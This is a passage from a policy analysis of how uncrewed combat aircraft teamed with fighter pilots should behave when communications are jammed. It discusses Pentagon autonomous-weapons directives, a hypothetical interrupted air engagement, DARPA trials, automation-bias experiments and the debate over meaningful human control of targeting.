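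Self-defence is more complicated when the CCA might fire a weapon. The 2023 exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles requires operator supervision, so it may not cover an aircraft that has lost contact with its pilot. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that such weapons previously needed senior approval. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made armed robots easier to develop.

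The exemption is poorly suited to a lost link, because nobody can stop a CCA that is out of contact. An operator-supervised weapon is defined by its design, so a CCA might still count as one during a dropout, even though it has lost the supervision that justified the exemption. Shooting down a missile seconds from impact may still be acceptable, since the missile carries no crew and its course leaves little doubt about its purpose, but firing at the aircraft that launched it is much closer to choosing a new target.

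### The lost-communications rule in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon used to have an explicit rule for lost contact. Its 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, with "degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and attack on its own any target or target group that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

That sentence is missing from the 2023 directive, which replaced the 2012 one. The omission has a limited effect, because the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon applies whether or not the link works. A CCA with a mode for choosing new targets after losing contact would still need the senior review. The 2012 rule was not an absolute ban either, because officials could use a similar review to approve a weapon that fell outside it.

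But the old rule gave engineers a definite test, because they could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything new. The 2023 text instead lists degraded communications among many possible causes of failure and requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare and limited. Scharre describes this wording as softer than that of the 2012 text, which required measures to "ensure" robustness.

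The revision ordered in June 2026 could restore the rule. The White House memorandum behind it, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. Nobody can monitor or correct a CCA that has lost contact, which is a good reason for the revision to address lost links. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may cover some of the same questions.

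Even if the 2012 sentence were restored verbatim, it would not define how long a target selection remains valid. A target that the operator has "previously" selected might have been chosen ten seconds or ten hours earlier. The 2023 requirement to stop or ask for further input once the intended time has passed helps a little. An isolated CCA can't ask, so it has to stop. But if the pilot never set a time limit, the software has no definite limit to compare the delay with.

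The 2012 rule also doesn't define how a CCA should recognise a target again after losing sight of it. With the link down, the CCA must decide this by itself. Just Security says that searching for tanks that have scattered from a formation approved earlier would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear how far the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack that followed.

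The 2012 rule concerns whether an operator selected the target, not which aircraft attacks it, so wingman B could apparently take over wingman A's target. But the rule applies to a "system", which could mean one CCA or the whole team. B might also lack a sensor that the pilot was counting on A to use.

Recalling a weapon is harder still, because the safeguards in the 2023 directive depend on an order reaching the weapon. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions off and includes an ethical principle that people must be able to disengage a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

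### One interrupted attack

Suppose CCAs A, B and C are 100 kilometres ahead of the F-22. Three hostile aircraft, targets 1, 2 and 3, are closing on the CCAs at 500 metres per second. The CCAs can fire at 40 kilometres.

- **14:20:** The targets are 180 kilometres away. The pilot approves an attack on all three without setting an expiry time. The CCAs agree that A will attack target 1, C target 2 and B target 3.
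- **14:21:** A jammer cuts off the F-22, but the CCAs can still reach one another.
- **14:22:** After 60 seconds of silence, the CCAs switch to their contract, which lets them complete approved attacks. A radar aircraft now warns the pilot that target 3 may be neutral. The pilot sends a recall for target 3 and gets no reply.
- **14:23:** C's missile bay fails to open in a check, so B takes over target 2. Target 3 flies behind a mountain range, and B loses track of it.
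- **14:24:** Stronger jamming isolates every aircraft. B's radar finds an aircraft a few kilometres from where target 3 disappeared.
- **14:24:40:** Targets 1 and 2 come within range.
- **14:26:** The jamming stops, and the recall arrives four minutes late.

The case for firing is strongest for A, because the pilot chose target 1 less than five minutes ago and A's own radar has tracked it since.

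B has a weaker justification for attacking target 2. The pilot selected that aircraft too, but if B knows its position only from C's last message, the information is 40 seconds old and the target could have moved 10 kilometres. B would have to find the target with its own radar and match it to C's track. Because B and C can no longer communicate, both might fire at target 2 if C gets its missile bay open.

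The aircraft near the mountains is the most dangerous case. Target 3 was out of sight for a minute and could have reappeared anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres. B might identify the aircraft as Target 3 because the group had three aircraft and one is missing, but an airliner or a friendly fighter could be in the same area.

Even if B identifies target 3 correctly, it doesn't know that the pilot has withdrawn the approval. It would therefore attack an aircraft that the pilot was trying to spare, and would still satisfy the 2012 rule because an authorised operator had previously selected the target. The rule addresses only targets that nobody selected, so it doesn't cover a cancellation that fails to arrive.

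The pilot could have made the recall more likely to get through by sending it over several routes, such as a satellite or a relay aircraft. Between 14:22 and 14:24, it had to reach only one CCA, which could have passed it to the others. From 14:24, it would have had to reach B directly. The CCAs would also have to check that the recall was genuine, or an enemy could disarm them with a false one.

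### Evidence from tests and from war

The best public test of how uncrewed aircraft work together without a link to a pilot is DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. In trials that DARPA described in 2018 and 2019, up to six small Tigershark drones flew at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona alongside as many as 24 simulated ones. A person gave them objectives, and testers then degraded or cut off communications and satellite navigation. DARPA reported that the drones kept to the intent of the mission plan without live human direction. They located and attacked simulated targets behind simulated air defences, including targets that appeared during the mission.

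CODE showed that a team could keep searching and dividing up work over a very poor network. It is weaker evidence about CCAs in air combat, because Tigersharks are slow propeller aircraft and the weapons were simulated. DARPA's public descriptions also don't make clear whether a person approved each target that appeared after contact failed. If nobody did, the experiment tested behaviour that the 2012 rule prohibited for semi-autonomous weapons. That would be reasonable in an experiment, but it would not show that commanders would allow it with live missiles.

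Weapons used in wars have gone further, though most are cheap drones that destroy themselves in the attack. Just Security describes several. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target that an operator had selected after losing the data connection. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups at Russian airfields, and the drones could adjust their flight paths and pick out targets after losing the radio signal. Russia's V2U can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

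Completing a chosen attack without a link is therefore technically feasible, at least against vehicles and parked aircraft. Finding the right fighter again in a crowded sky is a different problem. There is also less reason to let a CCA attack without a link, because it can bring its missiles home and try again, whereas a one-way drone that doesn't attack is usually lost anyway.

The loss of a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large combat drone, is a closer parallel because the drone was flying with a crewed fighter. The drone fell near Kostiantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory, on 5 October 2024. Video from the ground appeared to show another jet shooting it down, and reports generally identified that jet as the accompanying Russian fighter, probably a Su-57. The usual explanation is that the Russians lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep Ukraine from capturing it intact.

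Without an official Russian account, outsiders cannot tell whether the radio link, the flight controls or something else failed. A good communications-out contract would help with a broken link, but not with a drone that could no longer steer. The Russian fighter was close enough to shoot the drone down, although the Ukrainians still got the wreckage. An F-22 pilot might not have that option, because a pilot 100 kilometres behind a CCA might be unable to catch it or even find it.

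American officials have said little about what CCAs will do when they lose contact with the pilot. In January 2025 Frank Kendall, then in his last weeks as Air Force Secretary, said a CCA that lost communications would return to base by default, which would take it out of the fight. Kendall wanted the aircraft under tight control and considered secure line-of-sight links essential. The Air Force may have changed what it intended since then.

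Makers talk more about what their aircraft can do alone. After the YFQ-44A's first flight in October 2025, Anduril said the jet carried out its mission plan and managed its own throttle without a person steering it. An aircraft like that should cope with a lost link much better than one a pilot flies remotely by joystick. But the statement does not cover what the aircraft would do with an approved target if it lost contact with the operator.

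According to Search, software may one day control a CCA from engine start until its return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". Read strictly, this would rule out completing an approved attack without a link, because firing is weapon employment. Search was probably describing the general division of work, not a rule for lost links. Air Combat Command, the headquarters responsible for the Air Force's fighters, has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals, which Search has reviewed. Communications-out contracts would naturally belong in those manuals, but the manuals' contents do not appear to be public.

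The Air Force has not said publicly how long a CCA must be out of contact before it responds, what authority it then keeps over weapons, or what route it takes home. It has good reason to classify these details. If an enemy knew, for example, that CCAs gave up an attack after 60 seconds without contact, it would know how long to jam the link.

### Expiry times, area limits and automatic return

An expiry time is the simplest substitute for a recall, because it works without a message. The further in advance the pilot approves an attack, the more likely the approval is to expire before a CCA can fire. In the interrupted attack, a three-minute limit would have expired at 14:23, before any CCA was in range, and all three targets would have escaped. A five-minute limit would have allowed A's sound shot at target 1, but it would also have let B fire at whatever it had found near the mountains.

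Requiring an unbroken track would allow A's shot and prevent B's, which no single time limit can do. However, target 2 would probably escape too, because B never tracked it. A contract could relax the requirement in an empty sky and keep it wherever there is civil traffic.

An approval to fire at a radar site on a hilltop could have a much longer time limit than one for a missile launcher on a public road. The pilot could renew an approval with a very short message, though each message risks revealing the F-22. The contract should also state whether the limit applies to launch or impact. If A fires at 14:24:40 and its missile flies for a minute, the missile launches before a 14:25 limit but hits after it.

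Area limits also guard against a CCA following its target into airspace the pilot never considered. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, and Human Rights Watch counts the area requirement among the directive's few improvements. The directive doesn't specify a size. A fighter flying at 250 metres per second crosses a 40-kilometre-wide area in 160 seconds, so the enemy can easily leave a small area, but one large enough to contain the fight might also contain an airliner.

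A CCA can keep to such a boundary only if it can determine its position, and an enemy that jams its datalink may also jam satellite navigation. The aircraft would still be able to estimate its position from its motion sensors. With a good set, the estimate drifts by very roughly two kilometres an hour, or about 300 metres in ten minutes. That error hardly matters for a 40-kilometre box but could matter beside a border.

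Automatic return is the most cautious option. It ends the attack, saves the aircraft and makes its behaviour predictable. But it also lets an enemy remove a CCA and its missiles from the fight by jamming alone, and it could leave a tanker unprotected. US policy doesn't require this much caution, because the 2023 directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not as avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

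A CCA that loses contact would often do better to fall back part of the way than to leave for the rest of the mission. If it withdrew from 100 kilometres ahead of the F-22 to 50 kilometres, it would receive the pilot's signal four times as strongly and would probably be farther from the jammer. The pilot would then have a good chance of reaching it with a recall or a new approval. If the F-22 held its position, the trip would take a little over three minutes each way, so the team would lose the CCA for about seven minutes.

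## Whether a quick approval gives the pilot real control

A pilot who approves eight targets as a group in 20 seconds has an average of 2.5 seconds to consider each one. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that approval given this quickly, over a link too slow to carry much evidence, is often a formality.

### The argument and the people who make it

The argument runs as follows:

1. Control over force requires a person's judgement about the target.
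2. Judgement requires relevant information and enough time to use it.
3. A pilot leading several CCAs over a weak link often lacks one or the other.
4. The pilot's approval is therefore often a formality.

Campaigners and lawyers mostly defend the first premise. Human Rights Watch, in its critique of the Pentagon's 2023 directive, prefers "control" to "judgment" because control covers both the mental decision and the physical act of preventing harm. Human Rights Watch (2016) had already pointed out that disarmament law prohibits several weapons that lack human control. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, proposes a treaty rule requiring "meaningful human control", the usual name for this idea.

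For the second premise, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that to step in, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working communication link or physical control. Asaro, a professor who spoke for a committee of scholars concerned with robot weapons, goes further and says that in every attack the operator should have full awareness of the target area, think actively about the attack, and have time to deliberate. Few fighter pilots could meet that standard even without CCAs to supervise.

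Christian Enemark, who studies the ethics of war, applies the argument to uncrewed wingmen in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025). Enemark imagines a drone that quickly sends its pilot a list of targets that includes a mislabeled civilian aircraft. The pilot might miss the error in the rush. Enemark presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it would happen.

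Some supporters of CCAs accept much the same conditions. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, expect the aircraft to help the US Air Force against China. They also argue that operators need to understand how the targeting system works, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choices.

Even if a quick approval doesn't give the pilot real control, a CCA that needs approval still holds its fire when the pilot is too busy to answer. The criticism applies to a pilot who approves a target without having judged it.

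### Judgement before take-off

One reply to the first premise is that somebody must judge the target, but it need not be the pilot or happen during the fight. Commanders and their legal advisers can spend hours deciding what evidence makes an aircraft hostile and where attacks may take place. If they do this well, the pilot only has to notice anything that does not fit. US policy leaves room for this. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

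An invented example shows how much planning can contribute. Suppose software correctly labels 95 per cent of hostile aircraft as hostile, but gives the same label to 5 per cent of all other aircraft. Twenty aircraft enter the area:

| Traffic | Hostile aircraft labelled hostile | Other aircraft labelled hostile | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hostile, 2 others | 17.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 per cent |
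| 2 hostile, 18 others | 1.9 | 0.9 | 32 per cent |

The software is identical in both rows, but about one in 170 of its "hostile" labels is wrong in the first row, compared with nearly one in three in the second. Planners may therefore protect an airliner better by keeping civil traffic out of the area than a pilot could by studying its symbol for another ten seconds.

The planning only helps while the traffic resembles what the planners expected. If a storm pushes airliners into the area, the pilot sees the same label as before, with no sign that it has become much less reliable. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, shares with the Red Cross a general worry about more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. Judgement before take-off adds to the distance in time. It can replace most of the pilot's judgement if someone,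 perhaps the crew of a radar aircraft, watches for changes and can still contact the CCAs.

### Wingmen, controllers and homing missiles

The second premise may require more of a CCA's pilot than is required of pilots today. A fighter pilot often fires beyond visual range at an aircraft that a controller has declared hostile, without being able to check the controller's evidence. A flight lead may clear a human wingman to attack something that only the wingman can see. A homing missile finishes its attack by itself. According to the ICRC (2016), some weapons already in use, including a broad group of defensive weapons that attack objects, select and attack targets without human intervention once a person has activated them. If all this counts as human control, a quick approval of a CCA's target might too.

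The comparison with a human wingman is limited, because a wingman cleared to attack still looks at the target and can hold fire on seeing an airliner. The lead has not judged the target, but the wingman has and can answer for it afterwards. When a CCA's software finds, identifies and proposes a target, the pilot may be the only person able to judge it.

Search, the test pilot, adds that a lead can expect a human wingman to make the assumptions any reasonable person would, but can't expect this of software. A software bug could also affect every CCA in the formation at once, so agreement between two CCAs is less reassuring than agreement between two human wingmen.

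A homing missile doesn't exercise judgement either, but it has much less to decide, and its flight is usually over within minutes, so the situation has less time to change.

The comparison with a controller is more convincing. If a person aboard a radar aircraft has examined four tracks and declared them hostile, the fighter pilot's two-second approval adds little, but it rests on a judgement that someone had the time and information to make. The worrying case is when software supplied the label, the controller passed it on, and the pilot assumed the controller had checked it.

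### Targets that are plainly military

Pilots may also need less information than the third premise implies. For example, a pilot does not need a photograph to tell that four fast jets are not airliners if they fly in formation, use fighter radars and have just launched missiles.

The Red Cross's own proposals partly support this reply. The ICRC (2022) recommends limiting autonomous weapons to targets such as "military objectives by nature", and to situations without civilians. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* treats the type of target as perhaps the most important factor, and raises the deepest concerns about weapons that target people directly. A fighter has a person inside, but the CCA's sensors search for the aircraft. By these standards, an attack on a fighter over open sea raises fewer objections than an attack on a lorry in a town.

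Ground targets are harder because many civilian objects resemble military ones. The pilot is therefore more likely to need a picture, which is slow to send over a weak link.

A plainly military aircraft can also be friendly or neutral. Allied fighters and those of neutral air forces near a war also have fighter radars and fly in formation, so this reply offers their pilots little protection.

The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for ground attacks and mixed air traffic, and much weaker for a formation that a controller has declared hostile in airspace closed to other traffic. Between these extremes, much depends on whether hurried people notice a machine's mistakes.

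### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal more readily than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's good advice.

The largest relevant experiment had 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

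People changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice than none or a lot. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

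Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable, since the advice was often right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. A trained pilot would probably have more confidence in their own judgement.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The difference remained after allowing for the cadets' better practice scores and greater knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers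 nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing.

This is encouraging for the military, but the cause is uncertain. The difference may come from what West Point teaches about AI and decisions in war, or from how it selects its students. Timing may also matter, because the cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

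The same experiment put algorithm aversion at about 45 per cent in both groups, but this probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as rejecting it. The totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include many trials in which people already agreed with the AI.

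However, rejecting good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Search expects a milder form of this problem with CCAs, in which pilots without good guidance will rely on intuition in combat and discard whatever they don't understand.

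Another experiment comes closer to a pilot's work with several drones. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), which has an author from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, 41 people each supervised four simulated drones that looked for soldiers along possible convoy routes. Everyone flew a five-minute mission in each of four modes. The drones classified targets correctly about 92 per cent of the time, and the participants knew the drones made mistakes.

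| Mode | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | People who chose a route with enemies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person classifies every target | 84.3 per cent | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Drone suggests, person classifies | 85.0 per cent | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Drone classifies, person confirms or changes | 89.1 per cent | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Drone classifies and files the result, person may correct it | 88.5 per cent | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

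Letting the drone classify first improved accuracy and reduced workload. The two modes that worked this way were about equally accurate overall, but more of the drones' wrong labels went uncorrected in the mode that didn't require a person to confirm them. This supports approval over a veto, though each mission had only two wrong labels to catch. The mode without confirmation also let people correct a label afterwards, whereas a missile strike can't be reversed.

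Expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. The 2026 medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Mammograms are much more ambiguous than the cadets' aircraft, which people could check against three features of the wings and tail. A doubtful radar track may be more like a mammogram.

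### How far the experiments apply to a cockpit

None of these experiments used fighter pilots. Olson and Sarter studied airline pilots, whose skills are closer, and found that they did worse at spotting bad proposals under time pressure, but the study did not involve weapons. The best-known evidence on weapons operators comes from two accidents in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and three people were killed. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, to which a habit of relying on automatic settings contributed. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the Patriot needed a human decision, but excess trust made it an autonomous weapon in practice. Analysts also blamed poor training and a lack of time and awareness, so the accidents cannot show how much automation bias contributed.

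The problem could be worse in a cockpit than in the experiments. The volunteers who judged aircraft gave their own answer before they saw any advice, but a pilot would normally see the CCA's label first and might never form an independent opinion. The volunteers also had a picture to check, while a pilot may have only a symbol and a percentage. About half of the advice was wrong, which should have kept the volunteers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its quality varied. Pilots may therefore be most likely to miss a CCA's mistake after it has been right many times in a row.

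Responsibility and training can reduce overreliance on automation. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises flight-simulator experiments in which people relied less on automation when they were responsible for overall performance or accuracy. In another experiment, people who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had not. The Air Force could include both measures in CCA training at little cost, though encouragement to verify is of little use when a pilot has only two seconds to respond.

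The experiments give good reason to expect that pilots will sometimes approve a wrong target they could have caught, but they do not show how often CCA pilots would do so. Researchers could measure this in a simulator by inserting a few wrong labels among hundreds of correct ones and recording how many of the wrong ones pilots approve while under attack.

### The argument from jamming

Some military writers look at the same weak link and draw the opposite conclusion. In outline:

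1. A capable enemy will often cut the link between pilots and CCAs.
2. A CCA that needs a person to select each target cannot attack new ones while the link is down.
3. An enemy whose aircraft choose their own targets will keep attacking.
4. The losses that follow would be worse than the additional mistakes machines would make.
5. CCAs should therefore be able to choose targets alone when they lose contact.

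CSIS supplies much of the material for this argument. It calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. CSIS asks the United States to start experimenting in its own exercises, which is a more modest demand than the fifth step and easier to accept.

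The first premise holds for some fights, although jamming may cut off the F-22 and leave the CCAs in contact with one another. The second is true but applies more narrowly than it seems to. CSIS's description of drones that fall out of the sky without a link refers to remotely piloted aircraft. Without a link, a CCA keeps flying, can still jam and scout, and under US policy may attack targets that a person has already selected. It loses only the opportunities that appear during the break.

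The evidence for the third premise is mixed. CSIS writes both that nobody has fielded truly complete autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Its main example, the Russian V2U, is a one-way attack drone, so the V2U's record is weak evidence about air combat. Still, an American air force that waited for proof might have to respond during a war.

A CCA's own choice of targets is also less reliable under jamming, because an enemy that attacks the datalink will probably try to deceive the aircraft's sensors too. Hayhurst and colleagues describe Chinese military thinking on electronic warfare as "hide the real and inject the false". The CCA would then be choosing targets when it was most likely to mistake a decoy or a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and nobody could correct it.

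The fourth premise is the hardest to settle because it compares the aircraft and crews a force would lose by waiting with the people it would kill by mistake, and no one has good estimates of either. The answer could be very different for defending a tanker against fighters than for searching for lorries behind enemy lines.

The sceptics' argument that a pilot's approval is only a formality gives at least as much reason to make approval more informative as to remove it. A defender of machine choice can argue that if the sceptics are right, little should be lost by removing approval. But approval is unlikely to be a formality every time, and removing it would eliminate the cases in which a pilot catches an error or does not answer.

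### Disagreements about facts and values

Officials, military authors and critics all say that people should remain responsible for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Enemark notes that no government has publicly called for handing all of a weapon's functions to AI. Despite this general agreement, there is a dispute about what a responsible person has to do.

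In 2023, a Pentagon official told campaigners that the new directive on autonomous weapons had dropped the word "control" from one passage for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how it differed from "judgement". Human Rights Watch replied that the directive still did not define an appropriate level of judgement or settle who decides it. The Pentagon can fairly answer that no single level suits both a missile defence system and a drone over a city, but critics can fairly object that without a minimum, nobody can show that a commander fell below the standard.

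Several of the disagreements are factual, and tests could narrow them. They include how often pilots catch a wrong label in the time they have, whether software misidentifies aircraft more often than tired people do, how long jamming would last, and whether it would isolate the CCAs from one another.

If the tests showed that software made half as many identification errors as pilots, some critics would change their minds. Others would not, because their objection concerns values. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects to weapons that attack on the basis of sensor processing instead of human inputs, and even a very accurate weapon could do that. Enemark holds that AI cannot bear moral responsibility, however well it performs. Anyone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should prefer the more accurate software, but people who think a person must answer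 for each death may accept a higher number.

The two sides also disagree about what to do until there is more evidence. The ICRC (2026) sees a growing threat to human control from swarms, AI in targeting, and looser limits on where and against what states use autonomous weapons. It wants binding rules urgently. CSIS wants faster experiments because it fears falling behind, and both could be right about the dangers they describe.

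### Alternatives to wider delegation

A better link would help most with ground attacks, where the pilot often has longer to look at a picture because the target, such as a parked launcher, isn't approaching. But more data could add to the overload that Cropsey warned about. According to Enemark, the director of Boeing's uncrewed wingman programme has also acknowledged this risk.

A controller elsewhere could judge targets without also flying a fighter. An operator aboard a radar aircraft has already directed an MQ-28 in a live missile test. The longer link is easier to jam, so this arrangement is most useful before the CCAs reach the jammer, while the controller can still examine the tracks. The controller would need independent evidence, not just a copy of the CCA's label. In one simulator study that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people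 working alone.

Giving each pilot fewer CCAs frees some attention but does not reduce the number of targets. In the earlier example, a pilot with a fifth of their attention to spare had time to judge one of eight targets. If halving the number of CCAs doubled the pilot's spare attention, they could judge two. A pilot could judge a much larger share only if other pilots took on some of the targets as well as some of the CCAs.

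Narrower tasks look more promising. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. An operating radar gives software a much clearer signal than a lorry does, and software limited to one distinctive kind of target has fewer ways to make a mistake. It would still need limits on place and time, because a radar can stand beside a hospital or belong to a neutral country. Under US policy, a CCA that chose which radars to attack would still count as autonomous.

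Designers could also slow the machine down so that it proposes targets no faster than the pilot can judge them, but Enemark doubts that a force trying to outpace an enemy would accept this. Hayhurst and colleagues suggest that brain-computer interfaces might instead speed the pilot up. Enemark opposes this because pilots who felt that the machine's output was their own thought would have no reason to override it.

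The last alternative is to let some targets go. *Search* objects that a force unwilling to let CCAs improvise should buy remotely controlled drones or missiles instead. That seems too strong if improvising includes choosing targets, because a CCA barred from choosing them could still find its own route, position its sensors well and work out how to carry out an approved attack. The risk of letting a target go depends on the target. A radar site will often still be within reach the next day, but a fighter might shoot down the tanker within minutes.
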